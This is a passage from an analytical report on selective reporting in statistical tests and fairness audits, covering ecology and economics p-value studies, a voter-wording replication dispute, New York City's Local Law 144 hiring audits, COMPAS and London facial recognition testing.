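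They then looked at the distribution of p-values to work out what had happened to the missing results. When there is no real difference, all p-values are equally likely, so each interval of width 0.05 should contain about 5% of them. Selective reporting removes results below 0.05 and leaves the rest of the distribution flat. Reverse p-hacking in small steps, such as dropping one animal at a time until significance disappears, moves those results to just above 0.05, creating an excess there as well as a shortage below.

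Chuard and colleagues found no such pile among 427 exact p-values from 188 articles. P-values were scarce everywhere below 0.10, and there were fewer between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. They consider selective reporting the simplest explanation, but concede that their test for reverse p-hacking was weak, since many ways of adjusting an analysis would push a p-value well past 0.10. The distribution also leaves out results that some articles reported only as "NS" or "P > 0.05", in some cases for as many as 17 variables at once.

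The literature can also contain too few significant differences without anyone having hidden a test. Some experimenters reshuffle their animals before the experiment starts until the groups look alike, which is a legitimate way to improve a design, but they may then write only that they assigned the animals at random.

### Balance and placebo tests in economics

Economists have collected more data on the same question and tried to rule out reshuffling. Snyder and Zhuo (2023), in *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, gathered 29,776 tests from 893 articles in 59 economics journals. They call these "sniff tests", because a significant result suggests that something is wrong with the study. The cleanest subset is 2,953 balance tests, which check whether randomly assigned groups were alike at the start. These come only from experiments in which reshuffling was unlikely,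 for example because a public lottery decided who received the treatment.

In these experiments, 4.6% of p-values were below 0.05, 2.5% were between 0.05 and 0.10, and 3.3% were between 0.10 and 0.15. That makes about 10.4% below 0.15, where 15% would be expected. The size of the loss depends on how it happened. Write $r$ for the expected share and $q$ for the published share. If researchers adjusted their tests so that low p-values became higher ones, the total number of tests stayed the same, and the share of low p-values removed is

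$$\frac{r-q}{r} = \frac{0.15-0.104}{0.15} \approx 31\%$$

If the tests disappeared altogether, the published total shrank too, so more of them must have gone missing to bring the share down to 10.4%. The formula is then

$$\frac{r-q}{r(1-q)} \approx 34\%$$

Snyder and Zhuo conclude that about a third of these low p-values never reached print. Their abstract calls them "significant", but the category includes everything below 0.15. Of the published p-values, 4.6% were below 0.05, with a standard error of 0.9 points. This is close to the 5% expected by chance, so it is no evidence of a shortage below that threshold. Nearly all the missing results had p-values between 0.05 and 0.15. A few botched randomisations could have added very low p-values and hidden a loss below 0.05, but the data can't confirm this. The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier paper, *Sniff Tests as a Screen in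 the Publication Process* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2018), estimated the loss at 46% using a model with stronger assumptions.

Placebo tests give clearer evidence at the 5% threshold. An economist who argues that a law raised wages in 2010 might run the same analysis on 2005, when the law did not exist. A significant effect in 2005 would cast doubt on the method. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, registered their analysis plan before a research assistant gave them the list of candidate articles. Their final sample had 377 articles from 11 journals, published between 2009 and 2021, with a median of eight placebo tests each.

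Dreber and colleagues mainly measured the share of placebo tests that were significant in the same direction as the article's main finding, since those do the most damage to that finding. Chance alone should produce 2.5%, but they found 1.29% (P < 0.00001). In both directions combined, 3.10% of the tests were significant, compared with an expected 5%. No article clearly described its placebo tests as having failed, although four were ambiguous. Dreber and colleagues point out that some placebo tests probably pick up real effects, so the true shortage of significant results is likely to be larger.

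They also acknowledge that they themselves had some freedom in deciding what counts as a placebo test. Leaving out five articles that they found hard to classify (only part of the results for one of them) would have lowered the 3.10% to 2.37%. They could not tell whether authors had withheld unwelcome tests or journals had rejected the articles that contained them.

| Tests | Expected by luck | Published |
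|---|---|---|
| Ecology articles with a significant group difference (Chuard and colleagues) | At least 5% | 1.6% |
| Balance tests with p below 0.15 (Snyder and Zhuo) | 15% | 10.4% |
| Balance tests with p below 0.05 (Snyder and Zhuo) | 5% | 4.6% |
| Placebo tests, significant in the damaging direction (Dreber and colleagues) | 2.5% | 1.29% |
| Placebo tests, significant in either direction (Dreber and colleagues) | 5% | 3.10% |
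| Mixed tests outside randomised experiments, p below 0.05 (Snyder and Zhuo) | 5% if the studies are sound | 9.1% |

The last row seems to contradict the others. It covers 16,063 tests, including placebo tests, specification tests and comparisons of non-randomised groups. Such groups often differ, and the real differences produce more low p-values than selective reporting removes. Snyder and Zhuo estimate that if these tests went unreported at the same rate as the balance tests, at least 40% of the original p-values below 0.15 came from real problems with the studies.

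### What can be carried over to audits

Fairness audits resemble that mixed group. Chuard and colleagues could measure a shortage because random assignment guarantees that the groups don't differ in the long run. Nobody knows how many algorithms treat groups differently, so the number of significant gaps in a complete record of audits is also unknown. If vendors withheld a third of their significant results, significant results could still make up far more than 5% of those published. Counting p-values in published audits therefore can't show that vendors withheld nothing, and it would reveal a shortage only if the withholding were extreme.

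It is also unclear whether auditors would withhold more than academics do. The biologists and economists had fairly little at stake, since an imbalance in body size might draw a reviewer's complaint or, at worst, a rejection. A vendor has far more to lose, and the unwelcome gap is the main result of the audit instead of a side check. But a court can order a vendor to hand over its files, and opposing lawyers are paid to look through them. The closest parallel may be drug-safety trials. Snyder and Zhuo note that John Ioannidis, who studies research methods, has described a bias toward null results there, but they give no figures.

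A test is easiest to leave out when readers don't expect it. Few readers would notice that an ecology article lacks a comparison of body size, or that an audit lacks a comparison by disability. The evidence from ecology and economics therefore applies best to voluntary audits, in which the vendor decides what to test. It applies less well where a client or a law specifies the groups and the metric, because an omission would then be obvious.

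Researchers also publish unwelcome differences when these help their case. In some economics studies, the groups differ at first, so the researchers use matching, which keeps only people who have a close counterpart in the other group. Snyder and Zhuo found a large cluster of p-values below 0.10 in tests run before matching and a cluster above 0.90 in tests run after it. Most of that improvement is probably genuine, since matching is meant to make groups alike. But a researcher promoting a method for removing bias from algorithms has a similar incentive to report significant unfairness before applying the method and no significant unfairness afterwards.

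Researchers can also publish an unwelcome result and explain it away. When a published balance test had a p-value below 0.15, authors treated it as a pass or blamed chance in 78% of cases. Chance is usually the right explanation in a randomised experiment, but it may not be for an algorithm, and an outsider with only one audit would find it hard to prove the vendor wrong.

### Replicators and the voter experiments

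Replicators can also have reasons to want a null result. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed one dispute, to which lead author Christopher Bryan was a party, to show how a replicator's choices can affect the result.

In 2011 Bryan and colleagues reported two experiments on US elections. People who answered survey questions about "being a voter" were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote than people who answered the same questions about "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the study with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. They ran it during the August 2014 primaries, nearly half of which were uncontested, and Bryan and colleagues objected that being a voter means little when there is nothing to decide. Gerber's group repeated the study in 2015, in three elections for governor and one for mayor, and again reported no effect.

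The reanalysis used the 3,078 participants from the 2015 study. Bryan and colleagues criticised two choices in particular. Gerber's group had surveyed people from three days before the election until the polls closed, so some participants had probably voted already, whereas the original experiments had stopped early on election morning. The main statistical model also specified 120 control variables. The software dropped 25 of them as redundant, and many of the remaining 95 were closely correlated, which gave about 7% of the participants too much influence on the estimate.

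Bryan and colleagues then ran every combination of choices they considered reasonable, 270 models in all. The wording had a significant effect in 137 of them, and the median effect was 3.6 points. To check whether luck could explain this, they created 10,000 datasets by shuffling the record of who had received which wording, and reran all the models on each. Only 3.1% of the shuffled datasets gave as many significant results. Adding 930 models based on the replicators' own choices lowered the median effect to 2.9 points, and the effect was significant in 507 of the 1,200 models.

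This is good evidence that the published null result depended on unusual choices, but weaker evidence that the effect is real. All the tests were one-sided. That is defensible because the original study had predicted the direction, but a two-sided version of the shuffling test would probably have given a p-value of about 0.06. Bryan and colleagues' most striking figure, 216 significant models out of 218, covers only people surveyed one or two days before the election. They chose those days after an algorithm had found, in the same data, that the effect was strongest then. They wrote that they were "not impartial arbiters" and used methods meant to limit their influence, but they still decided which models counted as reasonable.

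Gerber's group had meanwhile run a third experiment, during the 2016 presidential election, to answer the objection about unimportant elections. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, registered the design and analysis in advance and surveyed 2,219 registered voters in seven states the day before the vote. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% among people who answered unrelated questions about shopping. The difference between noun and verb was −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −6.5 to 1.3 based on the reported standard error. This rules out both the 2.9 and 3.6 points from the reanalysis and the original 11 to 14, at least for that election.

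Someone could easily have reported a success from the same experiment by presenting only Ohio. Turnout there was 10.7 percentage points higher in the noun group than in the verb group, a significant difference. The other six states showed no significant increase, and the Ohio effect stopped being significant after Gerber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and past voting. Because they had committed to analyzing all seven states, they reported Ohio as one result among the seven.

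A vendor that repeats a critic's audit is in much the same position as a replicator. It can report a large sample and many controls, which sound rigorous, while choosing conditions in which a gap is unlikely to appear. Bryan and colleagues mention a study in which 11.8% of people who received a letter from a charity donated. The replicators sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated, so no wording could have made a visible difference. An audit has the same defect if the algorithm rejects nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks avoided this in their hiring experiment by replacing a model that rejected nearly every candidate.

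Bryan and colleagues could rerun the analysis only because Gerber's group had posted its data. The critic is usually in a worse position, because outsiders can't rerun a company's analysis if it keeps its data private.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question about skin tone

Both sides of the voter dispute had reputations to defend. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much results vary when nobody has a reason to want a particular one. They gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone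 from photographs.

Twenty of the 29 teams (69%) found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and the other nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

That range exaggerates the disagreement. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which made it almost uninformative, and 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. Most teams therefore roughly agreed on the size of the effect but disagreed on whether it was significant. For example, one team's ratio of 1.03 was significant, while another's ratio of 1.18 was not.

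The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Ten teams at first controlled for a player's club or league, and one team leader suspected that this explained some of the non-significant results. The objection was that the data gave only each player's current club, while the red cards covered whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without these controls and let them decide which version to keep. The analysts had seen each other's results and discussed their methods before the final split of 20 to 9, so fully independent teams might have disagreed more.

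Silberzahn and colleagues could not explain the variation in results by the analysts' expertise or prior opinions. Of the teams with more statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others. Other analysts' ratings of each method did not predict the results either. The correlation between a team leader's opinion before seeing the data and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. But with 29 teams, its 95% interval ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so this is weak evidence that prior opinions had no influence.

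Of the evidence from other sciences, this study is the closest to a fairness audit, because it tests whether people in authority treat one group worse. It contains no fairness hacking, but its results show how selective reporting could work without any misconduct by analysts. Suppose a football league hired three of the 29 teams at random and published whichever of their honest reports it liked best. It would have about a 69% chance of receiving at least one non-significant result. A players' union that did the same would have about a 98% chance of receiving at least one significant result.

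These percentages do not apply directly to algorithms. The red-card data contained 146,028 pairs of players and referees, with repeated encounters that analysts could model in many ways. An audit that compares the selection rates of two groups involves fewer modelling decisions, so honest auditors would probably agree more often. But Silberzahn and colleagues fixed both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. A league that could also choose yellow cards instead of red, or nationality instead of skin tone, would have had many more results to pick from.

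## Published audits under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, sets the metric and the sensitive attributes that auditors of hiring software must use. Employers and auditors still make many other decisions, including whether the public sees the audit.

### What the law requires

An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores them, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest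 group's rate to get an impact ratio, and does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required groups.

The law sets no passing score, so an employer may keep using a tool whatever its ratios are. But employers must publish the ratios, and a federal agency or a rejected applicant could cite a ratio below 0.8, which fails the four-fifths rule, as evidence of discrimination.

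The rules require no significance test or confidence interval. Significance comes up only where the rules let an auditor use test data, meaning data that don't come from the tool's real use, if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit". The wording is odd, because statistical significance describes a gap rather than an audit, and it leaves the auditor to judge how much data is enough.

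Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if the group makes up less than 2% of the data. According to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*, the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

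The 2% threshold is a poor guide to which ratios are unreliable, because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 people, whose selection rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but in an audit of 200, the auditor must include a group of four, whose rate has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. The rules' sample tables include groups that small.

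### What employers and auditors still decide

The employer first decides whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one has to commission an audit. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

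The employer also picks the auditor. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool or has a financial interest in it (JD Supra, *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*). *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found through interviews that some employers had nonetheless audited themselves, on the grounds that another department counted as independent.

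An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they use it for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some results. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide a gap at one employer behind equal rates at the others.

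About 75% of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source of the data in the other 9% was unclear. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. When scores are random, about half of each group scores above the median, so the ratios differ from 1 only by chance, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

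The scoring rate can also hide a gap in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women will score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, about 12.2% of men and 7.8% of women will get interviews, and the ratio will be 0.64. The employer can comply with the law by posting the 0.82 ratio.

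Auditors also differed over the comparison group. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these were audits of HireVue tools by DCI Consulting Group, which described how its method of combining data produced such ratios. The choice of comparison group can change the ratio a great deal. If a tool selects 60% of Asian, 50% of white and 44% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.73 compared with Asian applicants, the most-selected group, and 0.88 compared with white applicants. An auditor may have a good reason not to compare against the most-selected group, for instance if it has only a dozen members.

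Employers post audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection. Because an audit is valid for only a year, some employers or auditors overwrote the old one by posting the new one at the same web address. The auditor can also change the period covered. Some 2024 audits appeared to reuse the previous year's data, some used newer data, and some combined the two.

### How many audits researchers found

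Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers then sent the employers a survey, and 23 of the 26 that completed it said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used tools covered by the law elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

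The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from only four months after the law took effect. Wright and colleagues' main difficulty, which they call "null compliance," is that an employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law or may not use a tool the law covers.

Several employers had posted the same report, so there were only 13 different reports, containing 386 impact ratios. Wright and colleagues write that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. They also write that nine of the 386 (2.3%) were below 0.8, so the share above it should be nearly 98%. Auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups, under the exemption for small groups.

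Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more reports, reaching 44 by early November 2024. These reports contained 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and position. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

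Their results look much worse for the tools, since 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because they counted audits, while the other team counted individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, roughly 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. A vendor could therefore say that nearly all published ratios pass the four-fifths rule, while a critic could say that most published audits contain a failure.

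None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The others showed no clear pattern, which suggests that some of them arose by chance in small groups. Even a fair tool that selects half of all applicants would typically have a lowest ratio of about 0.71 across 14 groups of 100 people. Without intervals, a reader can't easily tell such cases from discrimination.

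### Missing demographic data

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported that this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must publish the number of people left out for this reason, but doesn't have to estimate how including them might change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did that calculation. Suppose a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants have no demographic information. If all $x$ belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

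$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected everyone with missing information, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues divided both limits by the published rate of the most-selected group, leaving that rate unchanged.

For example, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. The published impact ratio is 0.90. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would fall to 450 out of 1,200, or 37.5%, and the ratio to 0.75. If the tool selected all 200 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

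They used this method on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, only 100 of the missing applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82.

The calculation shows that many of the published passes depend on people whom the audits left out, but the 70% is not an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues call the assumption behind it unlikely, and even the 28% is based on the assumption that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. Missing data could also turn a published failure into a pass. For the smallest groups, a few missing people are enough to make almost any ratio possible.

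Employers could reduce this uncertainty because they know whom their tools selected. If the company in the example reported selecting 90 of the 200, at most 110 could be rejected women. The lowest possible ratio would be 0.81, as long as the men's rate stayed at 50%.

### What auditors say about cherry-picking

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024 (the preprint of *Auditing Work* gives the number as 16). One auditor complained that the city gave almost no guidance on which data to use, and said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied ever doing so, and the remark doesn't report an actual case of cherry-picking.

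The interviews give better evidence of less deliberate distortions. Some clients gave an auditor little data at first and allowed full access only after the results suggested a problem. Another auditor said clients typically responded to bad results by insisting that they must have sent the wrong data. That may sometimes be true, but a client who checks the data only after a bad result will correct only the errors that make a tool look unfair.

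Some auditors also guess applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. Wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and the auditor mislabels a random 20% of each, the measured rates will be 48% and 42%, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.80 to 0.875. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. If it assigned people to the two halves without regard to the tool's decisions, the ratio would be close to 1.

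The new rule uses the most favoured group as the reference. This tends to make the other groups look worse off than they are, because their rates are divided by the highest of several noisy rates, which is usually too high. The auditor who talked about picking rows objected to the rule, and thought it made a biased tool easier to present as fair than under older methods, in which the auditor names the protected group before looking at the data.

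### Weak enforcement

An employer that hides a bad audit risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client to keep the audit private. The city also relied on complaints to enforce the law, and applicants can hardly complain about an audit they don't know exists. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

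In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticized, among other things, the city's poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for businesses, adds that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. Fewer than 17 companies may be involved, because one company can account for several instances.

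Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to scrutinise algorithmic decisions more closely. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic decision tools affect employees.

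### Whether employers hide bad results

There is some direct evidence that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its audit before their search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool, and it didn't answer their questions. Wright and colleagues also report that several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some interviewees believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They gave no counts, and people who sell audits have an interest in saying that tools need them.

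However, more than half of the posted audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected include a ratio below 0.8, so employers don't withhold every audit with a low ratio. They may withhold only the worst audits, or worry less about a low ratio for a small group.

The scarcity of audits is even weaker evidence of hiding, because an employer may have no covered tool or never have commissioned an audit. The high ratios also have innocent explanations. For example, vendors have known about the four-fifths rule for decades and have good reason to design tools that satisfy it. The table lists data that would help distinguish these explanations.

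| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Employers withhold bad audits | Auditors' records of every audit they completed, matched with those posted |
| The tools are fair | Applicant records from a random sample of employers, including those that posted nothing |
| The tools fall outside the law | A list of each employer's tools and how much weight it gives them |
| Employers ignore the law | City inspections of randomly chosen employers |
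| The metric misses real gaps | Selection rates at the cutoffs that employers actually use |

Auditors' records would be the most useful because they would allow a direct comparison of published and unpublished results. Eleven auditors produced all the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so a city agency with the power to demand records could start by contacting only a few firms.

Researchers could also run a partial check on the published audits, because even fair tools produce some low ratios by chance. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants and the reference group has 1,000 members. The ratio for a group of 50 will fall below 0.8 about 8% of the time, for a group of 100 about 2.6% of the time, and for a group of 500 almost never. The 2.3% in Wright and colleagues' sample would be suspiciously low if most groups had 50 members, but a sign of real gaps if most had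 500.

Gerchick and colleagues have released a dataset of the audits that includes group sizes where they were reported. A researcher could use it to calculate how many low ratios chance alone would produce, much as Chuard and colleagues did for significant differences between groups of animals. If the audits reported clearly fewer low ratios than that, it would be strong evidence that the published results are not a fair sample, since unfair tools should only add low ratios. The shortage could come from withheld audits, artificial test data, or vendors adjusting their tools on the same applicants that the auditor later used.

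## Disputed systems and court cases

In public controversies and lawsuits, two sides sometimes analyse the same data, so outsiders can see how much each side's choices affected its result. By contrast, an employer that posts an audit under New York's law faces no opponent with access to the same records.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. These are its results by race, with the first row calculated from ProPublica's counts.

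| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Did not reoffend, among those labelled low risk | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica emphasised that the errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low-risk label. Northpointe answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race. ProPublica's own figures support this for the higher-risk label, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants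 who received it reoffended.

Chance can't explain the disagreement. The gap in false positive rates is 21 points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 25. The gap in reoffending rates among people labelled higher risk is 4 points, with a p-value of about 0.05. This smaller gap could be due to chance, but Northpointe's argument doesn't depend on whether it is. If the gap is real, a higher-risk label slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Each side would probably have kept its argument after a larger study, because the two groups reoffend at different rates.

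In a reply to Northpointe, ProPublica described the dispute as a difference in perspective. The company's customers are mainly judges, who want to know how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway. Both questions are reasonable, and each side could answer the one it preferred with accurate figures.

Each side's preferred measure also had weaknesses that its opponent could have exploited. Northpointe's defence is weaker for the low-risk label: 35% of Black defendants with that label reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants (p ≈ 0.0002). This gap doesn't help ProPublica much, because it suggests that the label was too lenient towards Black defendants. The defence is weakest for comparisons between women and men. By ProPublica's estimates, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within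 two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A woman with a high score could therefore have used Northpointe's standard to argue that COMPAS was unfair to her. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

ProPublica was inconsistent about statistical significance. It tested whether a high score raised the risk of reoffending by the same factor for both races. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. ProPublica called this difference (p = 0.0574) "almost statistically significant" and concluded that the score performed differently by race. But when the equivalent test for violent crime was not significant, it concluded that there was no significant difference. Its main finding about false positives doesn't depend on either test.

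Some evidence also suggests that ProPublica did not report selectively. It published the 63% and 59% figures that supported Northpointe's defence. Its main findings also used the smaller of two ratios, saying that Black defendants were "nearly twice" as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, they were three times as likely.

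A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), reports that a mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. It did change the predictive values. With the overall error rates held fixed, correcting the mistake lowers the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend from 61% to about 52%.

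The correction makes COMPAS look less useful to a judge, but it doesn't settle the argument about race. If it lowers the odds of reoffending by the same factor in both groups, the 63% and 59% become about 54% and 50%. Those figures are still close, and the false positive rates still differ widely.

Meding and Hagendorff describe COMPAS as the most famous case of fairness hacking. That description fits the dispute's structure, in which each side used a different fairness standard, better than it fits the parties' conduct. Both standards were older than the dispute. ProPublica took its method of comparing errors from a 2006 study of a different risk score, and Northpointe's own earlier validation study had reported how accurately COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants. Each party may still have preferred its standard because of the results.

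### Live facial recognition in London

COMPAS produced large gaps that nobody attributed to chance. In a dispute about London's police, the main evidence of fairness was the lack of a statistically significant gap.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist of wanted people. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list.

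The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test their facial recognition software, NEC's NeoFace. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), about 400 volunteers and paid extras mixed with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. The laboratory then ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 police photographs, far larger than any the police used, so that false matches would be common enough to study. The table shows how many test subjects the software falsely matched.

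| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 (default) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 33 |
| Share of walks | 26% | 29% | 45% | |

Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at a threshold of 0.56, where two-thirds of the falsely matched subjects were Black. He judged the imbalances at 0.60 and 0.62 not significant. Under the study's criteria, a system performs equitably if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so he concluded that false alerts were equitable by sex, ethnicity and age at 0.60 and above.

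That criterion is easier for a system to meet when the test produces less evidence. Suppose Black subjects were really twice as likely as everyone else to trigger a false match. A test comparing the two groups, based on seven falsely matched people, would detect this difference only about 15% of the time.

The seven matches also don't clearly support the conclusion. Three were of Black subjects, when about two would be expected (p ≈ 0.4). None were of White subjects, who made 45% of the walks, and comparing White subjects with everyone else gives p ≈ 0.02. An auditor who chose that comparison after seeing that no White subjects were matched would be searching for a gap, but an exact test of all three groups together also gives p ≈ 0.02.

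The result for age is harder to defend. All seven people were between 21 and 30, and people of that age made about a quarter of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of all seven being in the same age group, out of the study's four, would be about 1 in 4,000. Seven people can therefore be enough to show that a system treats groups unequally, although they are too few to show equal treatment.

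Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, said in 2025 that the police were drawing "decisive conclusions" from "just seven false matches" (Biometric Update, *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*). He also objected that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the setting the police used. The laboratory did test that setting but found no false matches, so it had nothing to compare between groups. The police replied that the technology was reliable and had led to more than 1,000 arrests, and that only 1 in more than 33,000 potential matches in 2024 was wrong. That error rate measures how often false alerts occur, but not whether some groups get more of them, which was Fussey's concern.

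Mansfield also measured how often the software recognised people who were on the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points. The p-value was 0.051, so Mansfield classed the system as equitable on this measure too. Neither this result nor ProPublica's justifies a firm conclusion. ProPublica had concluded from a p-value of 0.0574 that COMPAS worked differently by race, while Mansfield treated a slightly smaller p-value as consistent with equal performance.

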